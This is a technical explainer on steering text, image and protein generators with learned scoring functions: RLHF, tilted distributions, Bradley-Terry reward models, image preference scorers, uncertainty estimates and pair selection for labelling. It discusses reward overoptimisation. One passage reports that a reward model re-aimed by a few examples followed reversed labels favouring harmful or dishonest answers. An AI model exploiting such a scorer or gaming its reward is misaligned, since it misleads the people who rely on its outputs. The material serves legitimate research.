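# Steering Generative Models with Learned Scoring Functions

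## What it means to steer a generator with a learned score

A generative model produces new text, images or molecular sequences that resemble its training data, but its users often need more than resemblance. To steer the model toward a goal, a practitioner builds a scoring function, a second trained model that scores how well a finished output meets that goal. The practitioner then shifts the generator toward high-scoring outputs, either by retraining it or by intervening while it generates. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chat assistants, where the scoring function is called a reward model and its score predicts human preference. The score can also come from clicks, an object detector or a laboratory assay.

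Meta's advertising tools include a language model that rewrites an advertiser's text in several versions. It was first trained only to imitate curated ads, without using click data. Advertisers often test several texts with the same image and audience, so the records contained pairs of ads that differed only in wording, with the click-through rate (clicks per view) of each. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring function on those pairs and used it to retrain the language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. In a ten-week randomised trial with 34,849 US advertisers, the steered model raised the click-through rate by 6.7% relative to the imitation model (p = 0.03). The steered model was the imitation model with this retraining added, so the gain came from the steering. However, clicks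 are a proxy for the purchases advertisers want, which are too rare to give a clean training signal.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an object detector to score finished images from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and trained the generator on those scores. If a prompt requested four giraffes, the score depended on how far the detected count was from four. Similar rules covered colour and position. On GenEval, a benchmark that also checks images with an object detector, counting accuracy rose from 50% to 95% and overall accuracy from 63% to 95%. By late 2026 the best reported figure for this family of methods was 97%, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). However, the same detector pipeline supplied both the training score and the test. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects, the steered model's numeracy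 score rose only from 0.59 to 0.68.

In the protein case, *ProteinGuide* (Xiong, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) sought more active base editors, engineered enzymes that change single letters of DNA. The team started with the natural enzyme TadA, whose editing activity is barely detectable, and two pretrained models that propose amino-acid sequences likely to fold into a specified shape. These models produce plausible proteins, but few are very active editors. The team drew 1,000 sequences from each model, measured all 2,000 in a bacterial assay and trained a classifier to predict which sequences are active. They then used the classifier to bias both models, without changing their weights, as they generated 2,000 new sequences. Mean activity, in log enrichment, rose from −0.28 to 0.66. The best variant's activity fell between that of two editors that correspond to seven and eight rounds of directed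 evolution, the laboratory cycle of mutation and selection. Xiong and colleagues count their own work as one round, but it took two rounds of measurement. The comparison with directed evolution also rests on only two variants picked for follow-up.

In each case the score exists only for a finished output. Clicks can be measured only on a complete advertisement, and giraffes can't be counted in an image that is still mostly noise. The generators work in small steps, and most of the technical difficulty comes from having no score for the intermediate ones.

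### How the generators work

Most language models are autoregressive. They write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far; the program draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, xₖ is the product of the steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

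The product is exact because it follows from the chain rule of probability. It also takes little compute, since one pass of the network over a finished text yields every factor (*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). The drawback is that the model commits to each token and cannot easily revise it later. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this is still the dominant design for language.

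A diffusion model works on the whole output at once. Its training relies on a forward noising process, which gradually destroys data and involves no learning. Treat an image x₀ as a long list of pixel values. At each step, shrink the values slightly and add Gaussian noise:

xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) · xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ · noise

Here βₙ is a small number fixed in advance. The steps combine, so xₙ can be computed directly from the original image x₀ as xₙ = √aₙ · x₀ + √(1 − aₙ) · noise, where aₙ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step n. By the last step aₙ is close to zero, so xₙ is almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser learns to reverse this process by predicting the clean x₀ from xₙ. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, moving part of the way toward its prediction at each step.

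The reversal works because of a quantity that the diffusion literature calls the score: ∇ log pₙ(x), the gradient of the log density of the noisy data at level n. It is a vector that points in the direction in which the noisy data become more probable fastest. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, write one common form of the backward step as

xₙ₋₁ = (xₙ + βₙ · ∇ log pₙ(xₙ)) / √(1 − βₙ) + √βₙ · noise

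A good denoiser already gives this gradient. If x̂₀(x) is its prediction of the clean image from x, then ∇ log pₙ(x) = (√aₙ · x̂₀(x) − x) / (1 − aₙ). Some networks predict the clean image, others the added noise or the gradient itself, and simple arithmetic converts between them.

The word "score" can mean either the gradient or the output of the scoring function. The gradient has one entry per pixel, exists at every noise level and describes only the data that the generator imitates, not any goal. The scoring function returns a single number for a finished output. From here on, "Stein score" means the gradient, and "score" alone means the number.

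Flow models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, are closely related to diffusion models. In the version that Liu and colleagues use for Flow-GRPO, a noisy image is a straight-line mixture xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁ of a data image x₀ and pure noise x₁. The network learns the velocity v, the expected value of x₁ − x₀ given xₜ. Generation starts from random noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity backward to t = 0, with no further randomness. The velocity carries the same information as the Stein score, which equals −(xₜ + (1 − t) · v) / t.

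Neither design has an easily computed counterpart to the chain-rule product. In a diffusion model that adds fresh noise at each step, the probability of one particular denoising path is easy to compute, because every step is a draw from a known Gaussian. But many paths can end in the same image, and the probability of the image is an integral over all of them (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*). A deterministic flow has a single path to each image, but computing probabilities along it requires the divergence of the velocity field, which Liu and colleagues found too computationally demanding for training. So a steering method that needs the exact probability of a finished output can be used with ordinary language models, but needs some substitute for that probability to work with diffusion.

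### The common aim

Let p(x) be the distribution of the base model, which is the generator before steering. In RLHF, the base model has usually already been fine-tuned on human-written answers. Let r(x) be the score and q(x) the distribution of the steered model. If the generator takes a prompt, everything below holds for each prompt separately.

Raising the average score and nothing else is a poor aim. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, spells out what happens. If one output has the highest score, the best possible generator produces that output every time. If several outputs tie for the top, infinitely many generators are equally good, and the objective has no preference between one that repeats a single winner and one that keeps all the variety of the base model. Practitioners therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

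J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q(x) / p(x))]

E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is zero when q and p agree and grows as q favours outputs that p rarely produces. The positive number α sets how much a point of score counts relative to a nat of divergence. The objective comes from control theory, and researchers adapted it to language models in 2019. Jiang and colleagues used it for the ad writer and added a penalty on length because the ads otherwise became too long.

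The best q has an explicit form, the tilted distribution:

q⋆(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/α)

The proof is short. Take any q and compute its divergence from q⋆. Since log q⋆(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/α − log Z,

KL(q ‖ q⋆) = KL(q ‖ p) − E_q[r(x)]/α + log Z = log Z − J(q)/α

and therefore

J(q) = α · log Z − α · KL(q ‖ q⋆)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals q⋆ and negative otherwise. So q⋆ is the only maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is α · log Z.

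Suppose a generator has just three possible outputs, and set α = 1.

| Output | Base probability | Score | Base × exp(score) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 2.154, and dividing by Z gives the last column. The average score rises from 0.5 to about 1.06, with a divergence from the base model of about 0.30 nats. The objective is 0.77, which equals log Z, as expected. A generator that always produced C would have an average score of 2 but a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, so its objective would be −0.30, below the base model's 0.5. With α = 0.5 the optimum moves further from the base model, giving C a probability of 0.66 and raising the divergence to 1.06 nats.

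Under this formula, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, since the constant cancels in Z. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving α, so a value of α means little without the scale of the scores. An output that the base model cannot produce stays impossible, however high its score. The tilted distribution approaches the base model as α grows and concentrates on the top-scoring outputs as α shrinks toward zero. Those outputs keep the relative frequencies they had under the base model.

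The formula also covers problems that do not look like maximisation. If the score is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that x has some property y, and α = 1, the tilted distribution becomes p(x) · p(y | x) / Z. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of outputs that have the property. Xiong and colleagues aim to sample from this distribution when they ask for active base editors.

In practice, training only approximates q⋆. At best, a network with limited capacity learns the closest distribution it can represent, as measured by KL(q ‖ q⋆), and optimisation errors widen the gap. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the exact tilt is a simplifying assumption. Overoptimisation is a larger worry and would remain even with a perfect tilt, because the exponential weighting that makes rare good outputs more likely does the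 same for rare outputs that the scoring function overrates.

### Steering an unfinished output

The tilted distribution ranks finished outputs, but a generator never chooses among finished outputs. It chooses a next token, or a slightly cleaner image.

Suppose that the three outputs in the table are two tokens long, that A begins with one token and that B and C share another. The base model picks A's opening with probability 0.6 and the shared opening with probability 0.4, and from the shared opening it goes on to B three times in four. How much more often should the steered model choose the shared opening? There is no score to consult, because neither B nor C exists yet. What one needs is a forecast of a particular kind, the soft value function:

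V(s) = α · log E_p[exp(r(x)/α) | s]

Here s is the unfinished output, and the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might finish it. For the shared opening, V = log(0.75 · e + 0.25 · e²) ≈ 1.36. For A's opening it is 0. The steered model should then take each step with probability

q⋆(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · exp(V(s′)/α) / exp(V(s)/α)

The rule multiplies the base model's probability for each step by exp(value/α) and renormalises. The two openings get weights 0.6 and 0.4 · exp(1.36) ≈ 1.55, which normalise to probabilities 0.28 and 0.72. From the shared opening, the same rule gives B about 0.52 and C about 0.48. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which is exactly the tilted distribution.

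The plain average score after the shared opening is 1.25, a little below the soft value. Using this average in place of the soft value would give the opening a probability of 0.70 instead of the optimal 0.72. The soft value gives extra weight to the rarer, better continuation, as the tilt does. As α grows, the soft value approaches the plain average, and as α shrinks, it approaches the best score still reachable from s.

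The rule works for any number of steps because the intermediate values cancel. Along a path, each one appears in a numerator and then in the next denominator. This leaves only the last value, which is the score itself, and the value before the first step, which is α · log Z, so the path's base probability is multiplied by exp(r(x)/α)/Z. Summing over all paths to the same output gives q⋆(x). *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem for diffusion models, where s is a noisy image and s′ is the next, less noisy one. The exact rule also reweights the initial draw of pure noise. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding result for the prefixes of a text.

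This rule is hard to implement for two reasons. First, nobody has the exact V, because it averages over every possible completion. With a diffusion model, one can instead score the denoiser's guess at the finished output, which is available from any noisy state. An autoregressive model makes no such one-step guess, so V usually has to be estimated from sampled completions. Second, the rule requires renormalisation. A language model can sum over a finite vocabulary at each step, but a continuous image model has infinitely many possible next images.

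One can approximate the rule separately for each output, or train the generator to follow it on its own. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes this as a choice about when to do the computation, since fine-tuning moves the search into training instead of repeating it for every new input.

### The RLHF pipeline and the decisions it leaves open

RLHF is the most developed version of this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, and engineers use these comparisons to train a scoring function to give the preferred answer the higher number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm raises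 the expected score minus the KL penalty. The algorithm is commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The ad writer is trained in almost the same way, with click records in place of annotators. Flow-GRPO drops the comparisons and scores images by rule. ProteinGuide uses no reinforcement learning and applies the one-step rule during generation.

Anyone who adapts the pipeline to a new generator or a new kind of score has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

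1. How to build the scoring function, and how to test it before anything optimises against it.
2. Which pairs of outputs to have people compare, when the budget covers only a few.
3. What to measure when the label is a laboratory result or a simulation instead of a preference.
4. How to apply the score to a language model. The simplest option is best-of-N, which draws N texts and keeps the one with the highest score.
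5. How hard to optimise, through α or through N.
6. How to approximate the soft value function in a diffusion model while it generates.
7. Whether to fine-tune the diffusion model instead, and how to do so without exact probabilities for its outputs.
8. What to change when the diffusion model writes text, where the outputs are discrete tokens.
9. How to notice that the score has stopped tracking the true objective (the judgment or measurement it stands in for), and which safeguards to put in place.

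## Building and testing the scoring function

The main kinds of scoring function differ in what they cost and in where they fail.

| Kind of score | Labels it needs | Cost per call | Gradients | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Comparisons between outputs for the same prompt | One pass of a network, often with billions of parameters | Yes | Outputs unlike those people compared |
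| Regressor | A measured value for each output | Usually negligible | Yes | Outputs far from the measured ones |
| Classifier | A yes-or-no label for each output | Usually negligible | Yes, but faint where it is nearly certain | Outputs that resemble neither class |
| Physics simulator | None to run it, some measurements to validate it | Seconds to days | Only if its code is differentiable | Conditions outside its approximations |
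| Rule-based checker | None | Tiny, unless it has to run code | No | Anything the rule leaves out |
| Vision-language model asked a question | None | One pass of a large model | Yes, for images | Details the model misreads, and matters of taste |

Some diffusion methods use the scorer's gradient to push an image toward a higher score. A text scorer's gradient is harder to use because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't change by small amounts. The gradient is also reliable only near the inputs the scorer was built for, so some teams train scorers on noisy images like those that appear during diffusion.

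A rule-based checker has no training data to drift away from, but it tests only what somebody wrote down. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread a correct answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. Many scores also combine different kinds of checks. The giraffe-counting score in Flow-GRPO applied a rule to the output of a learned detector, so it inherited the detector's mistakes.

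### Learning from comparisons

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(c, x) for the score of output x given prompt c. The model assumes that the probability of people preferring x₁ to x₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | c) = σ(r(c, x₁) − r(c, x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The likelihood of a set of n comparisons is the product of these probabilities. Training minimises its negative logarithm, averaged over the comparisons, with x⁺ for the preferred output and x⁻ for the other:

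Loss = −(1/n) · Σ log σ(r(c, x⁺) − r(c, x⁻))

Suppose ten people compare images A and B, made for the same prompt, and seven prefer A. If d is A's score minus B's, the likelihood is σ(d)⁷ · (1 − σ(d))³. It peaks where σ(d) = 0.7, so d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both images equally. If eight people in ten prefer B to a third image C, the gap between B and C is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The model then predicts that A beats C with probability σ(2.23) ≈ 0.90, although nobody compared the two. If all ten people had preferred A to B, the likelihood would keep rising as d grows, so no finite gap would fit best. Without a constraint, training therefore keeps pushing scores apart on pairs with unanimous labels.

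In practice, engineers build the scoring function by replacing a pretrained language model's token-prediction layer with a head, a small layer that outputs one number. If the head is linear and the rest of the network stays frozen, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two outputs being compared, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of RLHF.

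The loss depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 2.23, 1.39 and 0 for A, B and C fit the data exactly as well as 102.23, 101.39 and 100. Since every comparison is made within one prompt, each prompt can have its own offset, and r(c, x) + b(c) has the same likelihood as r(c, x) for any function b. A trained network does produce definite offsets, but they come from its architecture and starting weights, and the comparisons don't constrain them.

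A score offset that depends only on the prompt does no harm when steering within that prompt, because it cancels in the tilted distribution and does not change which output best-of-N selects. But a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better. An absolute threshold, such as releasing only outputs that score above 2, will be strict on some prompts and lax on others for reasons unrelated to quality.

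Adding two preference scores raises a separate problem of scale. The scale of a Bradley-Terry score depends on how consistently the labellers agreed. The same difference in quality becomes a gap of log 9 ≈ 2.20 if they pick the better output nine times in ten, but log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 if they pick it six times in ten. Public image scorers also differ in scale. *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) reports that ImageReward's scores typically run from −2 to +2, while *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that HPSv3's scores have a standard deviation of 2.8 to 3.5 within groups of images, depending on the generator. In a plain sum of the two, HPSv3 would largely determine the ranking. One remedy is to divide each score by its spread over the base model's outputs, though choosing the weights still requires judgment.

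### Learning from measurements

If each output has a measured value m, the usual choice is to train a regressor f on the squared error, (1/n) · Σ (f(x) − m)². Minimizing it gives the maximum-likelihood fit when the measurement noise is Gaussian with constant variance. Squared error penalizes a constant offset in the predictions. Adding 5 to every prediction of a perfect regressor raises its squared error from 0 to 25 but leaves a Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The predictions are in the units of the assay, so thresholds and comparisons between tasks are meaningful, provided that the assay's measurements are consistent across batches.

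A regressor can have a low mean squared error and still rank the best few candidates badly, because ordinary outputs dominate the average. This is a problem for steering, where the goal is to find extraordinary outputs.

Xiong and colleagues used a classifier for their base editors. A classifier's probabilities are absolute too, but they depend on the share of positives in the training set. If active sequences are rarer among the generator's outputs than in the training set, the classifier will tend to overstate the chance that a sequence is active.

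### How image preference models developed

The early image scorers were built on CLIP and BLIP, networks trained to relate images to text. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company to rank between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts from real users, which gave 136,892 pairs. They trained a BLIP-based scorer on these pairs and had to freeze some of its layers because it overfitted quickly. The scorer picked the preferred image in 65.1% of test pairs, against 54.8% for CLIP's similarity score. Two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time.

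*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected labels from the people who wrote the prompts. Its web app showed users two images and let them choose one or declare a tie. PickScore, a CLIP model fine-tuned on 583,747 of these examples, reached 70.5% accuracy at predicting users' choices, compared with 68.0% for human experts. Guessing scored 56.8%, since ties earned half a point. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, so their task was harder than the users'.

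The HPS (Human Preference Score) series also began with CLIP, trained first on about 25,000 user choices and then, in HPSv2, on 798,000 annotator choices. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) switched to a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and to 1.17 million pairs that include real photographs and images from newer generators. Midjourney users labeled some of the pairs, and 9 to 19 annotators judged each of the others. Of the pairs the annotators judged, only those with more than 95% confidence in the verdict were used for training. This keeps the labels reliable but leaves few close comparisons for the scorer to learn from.

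*HPSv3++* updates HPSv3 for newer generators. As reinforcement learning made a generator's images more alike, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which left less signal to train on. To address this, *HPSv3++* added 212,000 pairs of images, all from one recent generator, with separate labels for faithfulness to the prompt and for looks. Accuracy on HPSv3's test set rose from 76.9% to 86.7%. The spread of the new scorer's scores also grew during reinforcement learning, but this is weaker evidence because part of the scorer's training widens the spread directly, without labels.

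*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the more basic question of whether these scorers register what is in the picture. It held an image fixed and checked whether the correct caption scored higher than a wrong one. It also tested a plain vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose score was the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether this is a good image of the caption. Guessing gives 50% in every column.

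| Scorer | Human preference | Who does what to whom (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no training as a scorer, was the worst at predicting taste and the best on the other three tests. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes visual reasoning, but the table alone doesn't quite establish this. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, while Ma and colleagues say it was the earlier Qwen2-VL. The test also compares scores across prompts, and ordinary preference data don't determine how those scores should compare, so some failures may come from arbitrary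 offsets between prompts rather than poor vision.

Their other experiments are more persuasive. When they themselves fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on preferences, its visual accuracy fell too, and neither lighter fine-tuning nor averaging its weights with the original's solved the problem. Mixing in pairs that share an image but differ in the caption did help. These pairs also constrain how scores for different prompts compare. The resulting scorer improved GenEval results by an average of 4.0% with best-of-N and 5.5% with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N compares images for the same prompt, so any per-prompt offset in the scores cancels, and the gain there can't be an artefact of the test.

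As of late 2026, vision-language backbones have largely replaced CLIP, and newer training sets label faithfulness separately from beauty. Asking a vision-language model a question, without further training, remains a strong alternative for checking content. None of these methods guarantees that a scorer will detect visual artifacts.

### Attaching uncertainty to a score

A score may be unreliable because people disagree about the output or because the scorer was trained on too few similar examples. More labels would help only with the second problem. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a variance for each image to account for inconsistent annotators. For steering, the lack of examples matters more, because optimisation moves outputs toward regions with few labels.

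An ensemble of heads is the least compute-intensive way to estimate a score's uncertainty. The pretrained network stays frozen and turns each output into a feature vector z, and several small heads, starting from different random weights, each learn to score z. Their mean is the score, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, used 20 heads, with a penalty that keeps each one near its random starting point to preserve diversity. Another penalty pulls scores toward zero, which is necessary because of the free offset. Without it, two heads could agree on every comparison but appear to disagree because their scores differ by a constant.

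The Bayesian last layer uses a single linear head, r = θ · z, and computes how tightly the data pin down its weights θ:

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here u is the uncertainty, λ sets how strongly the weights stay near zero before any data arrive, and the sum runs over the comparisons. (The full formula gives more weight to comparisons between outputs with similar scores; *RewardUQ* omits this weighting to save computation.) Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and 100 comparisons in which the outputs differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. H is then diagonal, with entries 101 and 1. An output with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of about 0.10, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. However, neither this method nor an ensemble of heads can flag a flaw that the frozen features don't reflect.

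*RewardUQ* also covers two methods that adapt the network: ensembles of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to its layers, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the final representation to produce varied predictions. Its main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

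Model size and initialisation mattered more than the choice of method. The frozen-network methods improved greatly when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of existing reward models, instead of the general-purpose Qwen 3. Skywork's developers had already trained it on about 26 million preference pairs, while the comparison used at most 273,000, so much of the advantage may come from the extra data. It is still better to start from an existing reward model if a suitable one exists, but there may be none for proteins or other unusual outputs.

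*RewardUQ* did not test any of the estimates while a generator was optimising against the score. These estimates can also help choose which pairs to label next, a use in which errors do less damage.

### Scorers that can be re-aimed

A conventional scorer has one standard built in. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained one that takes a few labelled pairs as input along with the output to be scored, and adjusts its standard to match them without any change to its weights. It returns a utility and a confidence for each output. The utilities and confidences of two outputs define a distribution over the probability that one beats the other. The mean of that distribution is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and higher confidence makes the distribution narrower.

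A penalty during training pulls the prediction toward "anything is possible", and its effect weakens as the number of examples grows. With one example and the penalty weight the researchers chose, the optimal prediction for a training pair is 11/12, or about 0.92. The ordinary loss alone would push it toward 1.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and stylistic distractions, the scorer's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional scorer trained on the same preference data reached 70.2% with no examples, so the method offers little advantage for ordinary preferences. It is more useful when the standard changes. When the researchers reversed the example labels to favour harmful or dishonest answers, the example-based scorer followed the reversed standard in up to 89% of held-out pairs. This flexibility is impressive, but it is also a reason to control who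 supplies the examples.

### Tests before use

The first test of a scoring function is its held-out accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. The test prompts must not appear in training, and the natural comparison is how often people agree with each other. Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore reached 70.5% and ImageReward 61.1%. On ImageReward's data, as the table above shows, ImageReward was ahead, with 65.1% to PickScore's 61.6%.

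A scorer is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. To compute the expected calibration error, we sort the pairs into bins by predicted probability, compare the prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a scorer predicts 90% where the true frequency is 75%, its score gap is log 9 instead of log 3, which is twice as large as it should be. Doubling the gap has the same effect on the tilted distribution as halving α, so an overconfident scorer makes the optimisation more aggressive than intended.

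Public benchmarks are a good first test for scorers of text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them new and from real users, in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most domains the scorer must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best scorer listed averages 84.1%, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a particular letter. Newer benchmarks cover narrower needs, such as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether scores fit individual users.

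A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-16 sampling better than in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, those scoring from about 50 to 68 all produced similar results, and some top-scoring models barely improved the generator. These failures occurred when the reward model and the generator started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

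The remaining test measures the scorer's accuracy only on pairs of outputs from the generator it will steer. The generator produces several outputs per prompt, and people or the assay label a few hundred pairs. The test uses a single generator because the scorer has to separate outputs of the same generator during steering. Pairs from different generators are often easier because one image is plainly better made.

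Even this accuracy is an average over pairs, whereas optimisation selects the outputs with the highest scores. A scorer could rank 1,000 outputs perfectly except for putting the worst one first. It would misorder only the 999 pairs that include that output, out of 499,500, so it would be 99.8% accurate, but best-of-1,000 on this set would return the worst output.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models by reinforcement learning with 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true objective. The correlation between the accuracy of the reward model used for training and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

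Their theory explains part of this. In a simplified setting, the logarithm of an output's weight in the generator grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Suppose the ideal answer has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 0.5, and everything else scores −1. The average is then −0.08. The growth rate is 0.44 for the mediocre answer and 0.011 for the ideal one, so training can settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. A scorer that wrongly gave that answer −1 would be less accurate, yet it would train the generator faster. Errors on outputs that score below the average, or that the generator almost never produces, usually make little difference.

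Partial credit in a rule-based checker can cause the same stall. Shang and colleagues gave half a point for following each of two instructions. When one was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned to follow only that one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach the model to follow both, although partial credit worked better in other cases.

Shang and colleagues also tried an accuracy measure that doesn't penalize errors when the rejected outputs score below the generator's average. It usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did, but still weakly. A more direct check is to draw many outputs per prompt and label the highest-scoring ones, since steering will make those outputs more common.

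## Choosing which pairs of outputs to have compared

Generators produce candidate outputs much faster than people can compare them. Thirty candidate answers to a single prompt form 435 possible pairs, and the budget often covers only one comparison per prompt. An acquisition rule determines which pair to label. The simplest rule is to pick two candidates at random, and recent studies disagree about whether more elaborate rules are worth the extra effort.

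### Pair selection as a dueling bandit

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from each result. In a dueling bandit, the player chooses two options at a time and learns only which one won. Preference labelling has the same structure, with the candidate outputs for a prompt as the options and each label showing which of two outputs won.

Before the duel, the scoring function supplies a mean score μᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each candidate i, usually from an ensemble of small heads. An uncertainty multiplier k turns these into a lower bound Lᵢ = μᵢ − k · sᵢ and an upper bound Uᵢ = μᵢ + k · sᵢ. The Bradley-Terry model then gives an optimistic and a pessimistic probability that i beats j:

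P⁺(i, j) = σ(Uᵢ − Lⱼ) and P⁻(i, j) = σ(Lᵢ − Uⱼ)

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compares choosing pairs at random with several rules based on these quantities. It introduces the last two rules in the table.

| Rule | How it selects the pair (i, j) |
|---|---|
| Random | Any two candidates, with equal probability |
| InfoMax | argmax over i ≠ j of P⁺(i, j) − P⁻(i, j) |
| Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) | Draw a score for each candidate uniformly between L and U; i = argmax of the draws. Redraw until a different candidate comes top, and take it as j |
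| MaxMinLCB | i = argmax of minⱼ P⁻(i, j); then j = argmin of P⁻(i, j) |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) | i = argmax of one set of draws; j = argmin of a second set |
| DeltaUCB | argmax over i ≠ j of P⁺(i, j) |

Suppose that a prompt has four candidates and that k = 1.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
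| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

InfoMax selects B and C. The probability that B beats C could be anywhere from σ(0) = 0.50 to σ(2.6) = 0.93, a range of 0.43. For C and D the range is 0.39, and for A and D it is only 0.05.

DTS usually selects A and B. A has the highest draw about 81% of the time and B the rest, while C can't win because its upper bound lies below A's lower bound. DTS redraws until A and B have each had the highest draw. If it runs out of redraws first, it chooses the second candidate at random. MaxMinLCB selects the same pair without any draws. It picks A because A's worst case, a 43% chance of beating B, is better than any other candidate's worst case. It then picks B because B is A's toughest opponent.

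DeltaUCB selects the pair A and D because its optimistic estimate of A's chance of beating D is σ(3.5) = 0.97. DRTS selects that pair 81% of the time and the pair B and D otherwise.

At first sight, A and D are a strange pair to pay for. The mean scores already imply that A wins with probability σ(3) = 0.95, so the label will rarely be a surprise. Statistical theory supports this doubt. If the scoring function is a linear head on a frozen network, with features z₁ and z₂ for the two outputs and a probability P that the first one wins, Liu and colleagues give the information in one comparison, in their survey of RLHF, as

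P · (1 − P) · (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

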